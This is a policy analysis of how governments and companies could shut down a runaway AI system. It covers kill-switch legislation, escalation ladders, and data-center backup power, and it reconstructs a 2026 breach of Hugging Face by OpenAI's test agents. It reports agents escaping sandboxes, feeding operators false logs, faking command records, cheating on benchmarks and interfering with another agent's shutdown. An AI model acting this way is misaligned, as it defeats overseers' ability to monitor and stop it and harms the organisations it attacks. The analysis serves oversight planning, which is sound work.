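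Thierer's suspicion is justified for one part of the text, the power to suspend individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account or user that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, a violation of law, or even a breach of the product's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could order them to do so. The affected user might be a journalist or a political campaign, but only the company has a right to appeal. This is a bigger threat to civil liberties than shutting down a model for everyone, because it is selective and few people would notice. Limiting such suspensions to accounts connected with the incident, and giving their owners a quick way to challenge them, would do little to hinder an emergency response.

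Thierer also objects that a legal minimum can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. Supporters answer, in another endorsement from Lieu's office, that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Both effects are plausible, but neither side offers data.

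The details of the bill support Thierer on this point. Companies must "maintain" the ability to shut a model down, but they don't have to demonstrate it before an emergency, and the department verifies compliance only after issuing an order. The department's shutdown standards would be voluntary, and it could publish them up to 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules. A company could therefore sincerely believe it can shut its model down when its shutdown mechanism has never worked. The obvious remedy is a drill, perhaps twice a year, in which each company shuts down a working copy of its model while an inspector times it.

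Reason also suspects that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, eight days before the disclosure. They may have timed the introduction because of the Hugging Face breach, but they had already drafted the bill, which perhaps explains why it fits the breach so badly.

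Other critics think that a shutdown could cause a disaster. An op-ed in CyberScoop argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company that relies on a model could lose it without warning, and a foreign hacker would have a good reason to look for the switch. Under the bill, the secretary is to consider disruption to infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider requiring backups. The section on emergency orders, where the secretary has to decide quickly, does not repeat this. It would be simple to add it there, and to require the secretary to warn hospitals and utilities before their model is shut down whenever the danger allows a few minutes' notice.

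## Carrying out a shutdown

After an authorized official orders an AI system shut down, somebody still has to find the computers running it and switch them off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide on a shutdown but neglecting how anyone would carry it out. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system at short notice.

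Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, sounds less worried. The Arizona Daily Star quotes him as saying that stopping AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". Both views can be right, because shutting down a system is easy for someone who has physical access and permission. *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, suggests that permission is often the harder part. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Perez found no usable way to stop the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 AI incidents, and in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal. Few of the incidents can have been real escapes, so the proportions may differ in an emergency.

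### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | The agent has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
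| 3. Model shutdown | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Facility shutdown | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the operator of a shared data center | Officials must reach many private companies, may miss a connection, and have only untested or unsuitable legal powers |
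| 6. Cutting grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues write that agents may have evaded monitoring during tests, and that some have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes a security executive who advises companies to list their agents and give each its own identity, so that staff can revoke its access to particular resources. This would cover accounts that staff created, but not any that the agent opened for itself.

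Companies also shouldn't leave the shutdown to other AI agents. Financial Express describes an experiment on 17 models in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The tests were artificial and don't show that agents would resist a real shutdown, but a person or a simple program could shut an agent down without that risk.

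Officials would consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four possible reasons for such a failure: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. These may not be independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. If each had a one in ten chance, to use an invented figure, and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 10,000 emergencies. If one system could cause them all, the chance might be much closer to one in ten.

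### An agent on leased hardware

In the white paper's example, an AI developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data center, which many companies share. Over several weeks, it gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees.

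Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut down the model either, because the model's license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

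Only the firm itself is left to stop the agent, and the ladder omits it from model shutdown. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power, although this gets harder once the agent has acted beyond its original environment. In the example, the firm could presumably switch off its leased machines the same afternoon if it believed the warning, but it sees nothing wrong in its own records and has paying customers. It would also probably be too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover, so an order under that bill might reach only the developer, who cannot stop the agent.

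Facility shutdown looks like the best remaining option. The hardware is in a known building, and the operator could turn off the firm's machines while leaving the other tenants' running. But the operator has a contract with the firm and might want a judge's order before breaking it. Colgan and colleagues think that going to court is the realistic option if companies don't act voluntarily. The break-ins and payments would at least give government lawyers evidence to show a judge, which they would struggle to find for the 40 copies.

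If the operator refused and the court was slow, officials could turn to the companies that connect the building to the internet. Cutting every connection would protect the hospitals even if the agent kept running, but the agent could still reach them through a single missed line. The other tenants would also go offline. Having the utility cut the building's power would affect those tenants too, and might not stop the agent.

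### Why backup generators weaken the last step

Engineers design data centers to keep running through a power cut, with batteries powering the computers until the generators start. In July 2026, a power line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, caused data centers to switch to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). Such a drop would look to the utility much like a successful disconnection. Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power.

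Generators can run for a long time. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small site in Virginia that ran on diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. The federal government even relies on them. Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026) reports that during a heatwave that July, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning.

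To make a power cut work, officials would also have to stop the facility's backup generators. They would need to enter the building or get its staff to help, and anyone who could do that could switch off the right machines without involving the utility. Cutting the grid connection is therefore a poor substitute for shutting down the facility itself. It could still limit how long the facility operates, because generators need fuel and police could stop deliveries, but the agent might have a day or more to find somewhere else to run.

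Some of the newest sites hardly depend on the grid. Axios cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. The turbines that help power xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, are about a mile away in Mississippi, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. A Tennessee governor who wanted to stop those turbines would have to ask Mississippi's governor to do it.

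Colgan and colleagues limit their claim to moderately dangerous systems running on identifiable hardware. If a system threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Finding the hardware is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can happen at smaller, less visible sites. Colgan and colleagues also concede that shutting down hardware is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

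### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". He bases his framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly, the government needs a plan to contain the system, remove it and recover. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, and the only useful work is what was done beforehand to keep control recoverable.

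He calls that earlier work resilience. For example, engineers could build robots that stop unless people keep renewing their authorization, with the check built into hardware so that software cannot override it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass by hacking. Such measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits, so defenders would not have to outthink a system that may be cleverer than they are. He admits that his examples need much more technical detail, and it is unclear who would manage such an effort.

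For the costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems might react to each other too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. He recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that staff can reset quickly. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so he wants officials to take progressively harsher steps and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

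The harshness of the response depends on three classes of severity:

- Class 0 calls for targeted measures, up to disrupting a single data center.
- Class 1 adds restrictions on important infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 means a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure, including power, which he expects would affect billions of people through lost food, water and medical care.

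The Brown example would start in Class 0 because the agent runs in one building. The 40 copies are harder to classify because they take up only 40 servers, but those servers belong to several providers. Gruetzemacher expects responses to jump from one data center straight to much wider restrictions. A practical plan would need an intermediate response, such as wiping specific machines at several companies on the same day.

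Responders would also have to know early whether the incident was an accident. If officials mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reset the circuit breaker after an hour and release the adversary. The opposite mistake could keep harmless services offline for days. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he has not worked out how to tell the two apart in practice. He suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" for checks, which would make either mistake less harmful and so should probably apply to every shutdown.

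His rule for choosing a class is less convincing. He would use Class 1 or 2 once the incident had done about as much damage as the shutdown itself might do. This keeps the response proportionate, but like other triggers based on damage, it requires officials to wait for the harm to happen. They would do better to compare the damage a shutdown might do with the harm they expect if they do nothing.

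After containing the agent, officials also have to remove any surviving copies. If they restore the network or the power while one survives, the agent is no longer contained. In the Brown example, nobody could safely declare the incident over until investigators had checked a few hundred organizations for accounts the agent had created. The longer the checks took, the more the shutdown itself would cost.

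### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines which options might remain if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened large numbers of people and the survival of the US government. He considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore excludes cutting power to a data center, which he considers a better choice whenever officials can identify the target.

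Vermeer's most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, if each covered 100,000 square kilometers, with pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered.

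Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the strength of the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so a pulse could leave the country without electricity while many of the AI system's computers kept running, at least until their generators ran out of fuel. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

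Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult. Officials could try to stop networks from routing traffic to each other, but they would need control of most of the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States. They could instead try to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this may be more feasible because nine of the 12 organizations that run the directory's central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system might not need the directory at all.

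The remaining approach is to physically disconnect networks. There are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though private and satellite links would survive. Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, public safety, industrial controls and military operations. None would remove the AI system from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to find it without using the internet to coordinate.

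Vermeer's last option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centers, while its target would have to find machines wherever it could. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunter reliably under human control might prevent it from winning, and without them it might become a second runaway system. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND paper, would use these tools only to remove a system that officials had already contained, because the tools would not immediately cut it off from its computers.

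Vermeer finds that existing tools may not be effective against an AI system that has spread worldwide, even if officials accept enormous damage. He takes this as a strong argument for prevention. He also recommends planning with companies and other countries so that many local shutdowns can happen quickly. This planning seems the most useful advice in the paper, because it would also help with a much smaller escape.

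### Hospitals, banks and agencies that depend on the model

Even a successful shutdown could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions come to rely on AI, because cutting it off would also stop their legitimate work. He calls the likely costs "enormous". For example, a bank might lose its fraud checks, and a hospital might lose the software that sorts urgent test results.

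The government could also be one of the customers. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called an xAI data center critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. If a model in that data center got out of control, the Pentagon might object to a shutdown.

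Few organizations seem ready to stop an agent themselves. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey came from Kiteworks, a software company that reports on data security, so the figure deserves some caution. ITPro's experts advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model and arrange alternatives for the most important. Smaller companies may find this hardest because they have less money to spread across several models.

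This kind of preparation, like manual controls at a water company, would make officials more willing to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for the whole country, and would start with supplies of food, medicine and power.

*Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that regulators require AI providers to keep safer, weaker models ready. Customers would switch to them while the dangerous model was offline, as a hospital switches to backup power. A weaker model might do most of the work adequately, and staff could handle the rest by hand.

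However, the fallback model would have to run in a different data center, because shutting down a shared one would stop both models. An older model from the same developer might also have the fault that caused the emergency. The software around a rogue agent might be able to switch to the fallback as easily as a hospital's software can, so the fallback's provider would have to block the agent's accounts first.

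Officials could also restrict a model in stages. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* lists blocking users, revoking network access, stopping communication between servers, and reducing or freezing computing power. Blocking users first makes sense if people are misusing the model. If an agent has escaped, cutting its own network access would be a better first step, because blocking users would take the service away from users such as hospitals while the agent carried on.

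Going slowly is also risky, because each restriction could alert an adversarial system and give it time to react. Officials could respond to a suspected accident by taking one step and waiting to see whether it worked, but against an adversarial system they should prepare several steps quietly and carry them out within minutes of each other.

A drill would show whether these measures work. Somani and colleagues want containment measures to be "rapid and flexible", but a developer that practices only on its own servers will not learn whether a data center's night staff can find one customer's machines or stop a generator. A better exercise would start with an account number and measure how long it took to locate the hardware, reach the operator and cut every connection. Some hospitals and banks could switch to their fallback models during the same drill, at a quiet hour and with the usual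 model ready to be restored. If a hospital could not switch, officials would know to warn it first in a real emergency.

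## Whether a government could act in time

A shutdown that works in a drill can still come too late in an emergency. A government can stop a loss of control only if this condition holds:

detection + reporting + decision + execution < time until irreversible harm or spread beyond reach

Detection starts with the system's first act outside its limits and ends when somebody understands what is happening, so an alarm that staff misread does not end it. Better monitoring shortens this stage. Reporting lasts until an official with authority hears the news, and a phone line staffed at night can cut it from days to minutes. Decision ends with an order, and agreeing on thresholds and draft orders beforehand makes it faster. Execution lasts until the last copy of the system stops running, and how long that takes depends largely on knowing where the copies are.

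The other side of the condition can change too. Manual controls, patched software and well-guarded weights all give people more time.

In an invented example, detecting the emergency takes 48 hours, reporting it 24, deciding what to do six and carrying out the decision 12, or 90 hours in total. Halving the decision time would save three hours, while halving the detection time would save 24. A company that stops its own system without waiting for an order skips the 30 hours of reporting and deciding, so it can act in emergencies too fast for any government.

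### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 breach includes enough dates to test the condition. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The set contains 198 tasks that no model has solved, and the agents started looking for the answers elsewhere.

The agents reached the public internet on July 8. Early on July 11, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, including passwords and keys. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands there. Within the next 13 hours, the agents went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The attack lasted until July 13.

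Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. It did so two days after detecting the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Its report dates that contact to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16.

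On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognized two that it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

The agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took 12 days to connect them with the attack. A government that depended on OpenAI for the warning would have been more than a week too late to prevent the break-in, even if it could decide and act instantly.

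OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alarm to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal software server, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, the day before the agents got back onto the internet.

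Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on these signs. The alarm on June 27 worked, and responders found the right test. They lacked a rule for what to do when an agent leaves its test, and perhaps a manager who understood why that mattered. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

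The shutdown itself was also slow. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after investigating the July 19 alert, and by July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. It stopped all training and use of the particular model on July 25. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family. The immediate danger had probably passed long before then, but OpenAI took nine days to find every running version on its own computers. Officials looking for 40 copies at several cloud providers would probably take at least as long.

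### What the authorities knew and did

The FBI probably heard about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI noticed its own role in it. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports this order of events, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16. But the complaint concerned an unknown attacker. The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether agents investigated or simply filed the complaint.

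It is harder to tell when the White House found out. In *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, published on July 23, Rozen (2026) quoted an official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. That report came two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, though the briefing may have happened earlier. In the published accounts, private companies did all the containment.

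Congress took longer to respond. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions on September 9 with a deadline of October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). These requests were reasonable, but they came two months after the attack, so they could only help with future ones.

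Officials could have been most useful between July 16 and July 20. Hugging Face's chief executive later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. A government desk with a contact at each major developer could have asked all of them on July 16 to compare that evidence with their own logs. This might not have worked immediately, because Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then, but it would have taken only a few phone calls. Officials would not need a law to do this, since the victim wants help and an innocent developer has good reason to rule itself out.

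### Longer delays in other incidents

Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly because it is a technology company with a capable security team. Where the victim did not raise the alarm, it took much longer for anyone to find out.

| Incident | When the AI acted | When its developer understood | When outsiders learned | Delay from the first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | May 13 | Unclear; OpenAI's August 26 report covered part of it | An outside researcher found more in September | At least 105 days |
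| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | 84 days |
| Break-ins at three companies by Anthropic's Claude models | From April | During a review in July | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role | 10 days to public attribution |

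Medicare is Australia's public health insurance program, so a government was itself affected. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told the Australian authorities 10 to 40 days later. For those 84 days, the Australian government had no warning from OpenAI that it could have used to protect the portal.

Anthropic found its three cases only when it went back through its cyber tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and it disclosed them on July 30, according to Anadolu Agency. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explains that an outside vendor had mistakenly given the Claude models internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier. The Claude models may therefore have needed less skill to get out, but Anthropic took longer to notice. The speed of the review is encouraging because it suggests developers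 can find old incidents within days if they have a reason to look. Governments could ask every developer to search its past tests whenever one of them reports a serious escape.

Outsiders keep finding incidents too. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two accounts on Hugging Face in May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He believes catching this could have prevented the July attack. There is no evidence that the May probing led to a breach, but detecting it would have given OpenAI two months' notice. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees recognized another attack, on the software repository RubyGems, only after the Nightingale Collective found it.

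### What a reporting deadline would have changed

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and published a statement on July 21. Counted from that discovery, a strict 24-hour rule would have required a report by July 21, a 72-hour rule by July 23, and California's 15-day rule by August 4. None of these deadlines would have given the government useful warning, because the attack had ended on July 13.

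The results look very different if the clock starts at one of the earlier signs:

| Starting moment | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see unauthorized internet access, around May 26 | May 27 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Security alarm traced to a hacking test, June 27 | June 28 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Administrator-level takeover discovered, July 5 | July 6 | July 8 | July 20 |
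| Link to Hugging Face found, July 20 | July 21 | July 23 | August 4 |

The choice of event to report matters much more here than the length of the deadline. A report on the events of May with a 15-day deadline would have arrived a month before the attack, while a report on the events of July 20 with a 24-hour deadline would have arrived eight days after the attack ended.

A deadline would have helped more with the Medicare portal, where a 24-hour rule could have brought the notice forward by between nine and 39 days. Even then, the Australian government would have heard at least 45 days after the access. If OpenAI became aware of the access on August 26 or later, its September 10 notice would have met a 15-day deadline.

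Current state laws probably did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the breach might partly meet the deception test that California, New York and Illinois share, but doubt that it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the test also requires. They note that companies may not know whether an event meets such conditions until they investigate it, even though reports are meant to provide that information.

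They would have companies report what is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior, advanced hacking ability and failures of safeguards. The June 27 alarm would probably qualify. They also argue that companies could have more time to report events like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on repairs. This would depend on the law requiring a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with repairs, and that notice is the important part for an official trying to act in time.

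A rule this broad could again produce too many reports. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six successful results on its hardest tasks involved cheating. A narrower rule could cover any agent that reaches the internet or another organization's systems without permission, even during a test. It would have covered the events of late May and produced far fewer reports.

### CNAS's warning to Washington

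CNAS published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan ask for faster progress in the science of aligning AI with human intentions, oversight of models that companies use only internally, mandatory incident reporting, and more money for CAISI.

Alignment research would make escapes less likely, but would not help officials respond to one. The other three would shorten particular steps. CNAS wants reports to cover a company's monitoring systems and security practices as well as its incidents. This is the most useful detail in the commentary, because slow detection caused most of the delay in July and a company cannot report an incident it has missed. If officials had known in advance that OpenAI's monitoring of research tests was weak, they could have pressed the company to improve it.

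CNAS estimates that in early 2026 internal models were two months ahead of public ones. It proposes using White House guidance to extend Executive Order 14409's oversight to internal models, which would be quicker than passing a new law. This would also give CAISI's testers a chance to learn a model's capabilities before an emergency, rather than on the first day of one.

More money for CAISI, which CNAS had already called for in 2025, would mainly speed up decisions. The commentary cites recommendations of up to $100 million a year. A larger staff could have understood a report from OpenAI within hours, but no report would have arrived until the attack was over. Funding CAISI without requiring better detection would therefore do little to prevent a repeat.

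CNAS also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who warns that companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms somebody else. The known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg". If so, the delays in the table are probably too optimistic, since they leave out unreported incidents.

### Slow emergencies and fast ones

The agent in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks. Suppose it would take the agent 42 days to do irreversible harm, and a hospital recognizes the intrusion on day 14. If the hospital reports it within 72 hours, officials learn of it by day 17. If they then take a week to get a court order and the data center takes two days to carry it out, the agent stops by day 26, at least 16 days before the harm becomes irreversible. If the report takes 15 days instead, the agent stops on day 38, with only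 four days left. In a slow emergency, then, government action is useful and the length of the reporting deadline matters a lot.

However, the weeks are useful only if somebody notices what is happening. In that scenario, the agent gives its operator false logs, so the warning would have to come from a victim, a cloud provider or an agency that recognized the same pattern at several organizations. This is another reason to connect reports from victims with reports from developers.

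In a fast emergency, a government might have 13 hours to act, the time OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. Suppose the developer gets an alert after 30 minutes and reaches the right official an hour later. If the official then takes six hours to check the evidence and sign an order, and engineers need four hours to stop every copy, the response takes 11 and a half hours. That leaves 90 minutes for anything that goes wrong. If the developer used its full 24 hours to report, the 13 hours would pass before any official knew of the emergency.

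OpenAI is now building a faster response process. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring software finds concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given the company ample time to stop the tests, but barely enough time for a report due within 24 hours to reach the government. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about its own system after learning what to look for, and the same monitoring may miss an agent that uses a different method.

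Agents may also work faster than a human reviewer expects, and may hide what they do. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent successfully made it look as if it had run different commands. METR considered the faking small in scale, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors see. An automatic stop should still rely partly on records the agent can't write itself, such as network traffic logs.

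In the fastest cases, a government can help stop the AI only by requiring companies beforehand to have an automatic stop and watching them test it. Officials would still have work to do afterwards, such as warning other companies and checking for surviving copies of the AI.

### Limits of the 2026 evidence

None of these incidents was an irreversible loss of control. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves out of the company, and that their weights kept running on its computers. OpenAI could therefore stop them once it knew what they were doing, and Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials. The companies and the government were too late only to prevent the break-in, which was a smaller harm than an irreversible loss of control.

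The incidents also don't show how quickly a government would decide to shut down an AI system, because no official had to make that decision. The White House could monitor the situation in July without choosing whether to shut anything down. A real order might take an hour or a week, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't narrow that range. The same incidents don't show how fast a model could spread if it did copy its weights elsewhere.

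Detection may have taken so long partly because the damage was modest. A system that cut off a city's electricity would attract attention within minutes, although people might still take days to identify the cause, as the players in RAND's exercise found. The agents at OpenAI also ran without the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI says its production setup can cut the tendency to attack targets outside the task by more than a factor of 100. This makes similar behavior less likely in ordinary use, but it offers little reassurance about internal testing, where developers remove safeguards on purpose.

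One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, and several smaller incidents came to light afterwards. But if the next agent to escape does take its weights, a government that hears about it 12 days later will have very few options left.

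## British proposals for emergency law and the national risk register

Unlike the United States, Britain has a general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, that lets ministers make temporary rules in almost any serious emergency. It replaced older laws written mainly for strikes and air raids. The Act doesn't mention AI, but the British government would probably turn to it first if it lost control of an AI system or learned that an American company had. CLTR and some members of Parliament want powers written specifically for loss of control of AI.

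### How the Civil Contingencies Act works

The first part of the act requires councils, police forces, fire and ambulance services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies in their areas, keep plans for them and warn the public. A second group, which includes electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, must cooperate and share information. AI developers and data center operators belong to neither group. Slough, a town west of London, has one of Europe's largest clusters of data centers. Its council must plan for emergencies, but the act does not require the data centers to tell it anything about the AI systems they host. Ministers could add AI developers and data center operators to the second group by order if both Houses of Parliament agreed, which would be much quicker than passing a new law.

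The second part of the act contains the emergency powers. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The event can happen abroad. A runaway AI agent is neither war nor terrorism, so ministers would normally have to rely on the threat to human welfare. The act limits damage to human welfare to a list of harms that includes loss of life, injury, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy.

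Ministers would ask the King to make emergency regulations through the Privy Council, or a senior minister could make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary, and that the need is urgent. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including banning an activity, confiscating property or suspending another law.

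In return, the act requires the regulations to be proportionate and compatible with human rights. They cannot ban strikes or force anyone into military service, and any offense they create can carry at most three months in prison. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they last at most 30 days from the day they are made, although ministers can make new ones.

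These limits do well on the Cato Institute's tests for emergency powers, and better than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no expiry date and gives Congress no vote. The main weakness is the trigger, which does not require an independent technical body to confirm that there is an emergency.

No government used the powers in the act's first 20 years, so nobody knows how well they would work. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament instead.

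### Eight copies in Slough

Suppose that eight of the 40 escaped copies are running on rented servers in Slough, the rest are in the United States, and none has hurt anyone. The act defines an emergency as a situation that threatens damage, so ministers would not have to wait for a copy to attack a hospital. They would still need some evidence that the threat was serious, such as a report from AISI that the model could break into hospital networks. A statement that the agent had copied itself might not be enough to persuade a judge.

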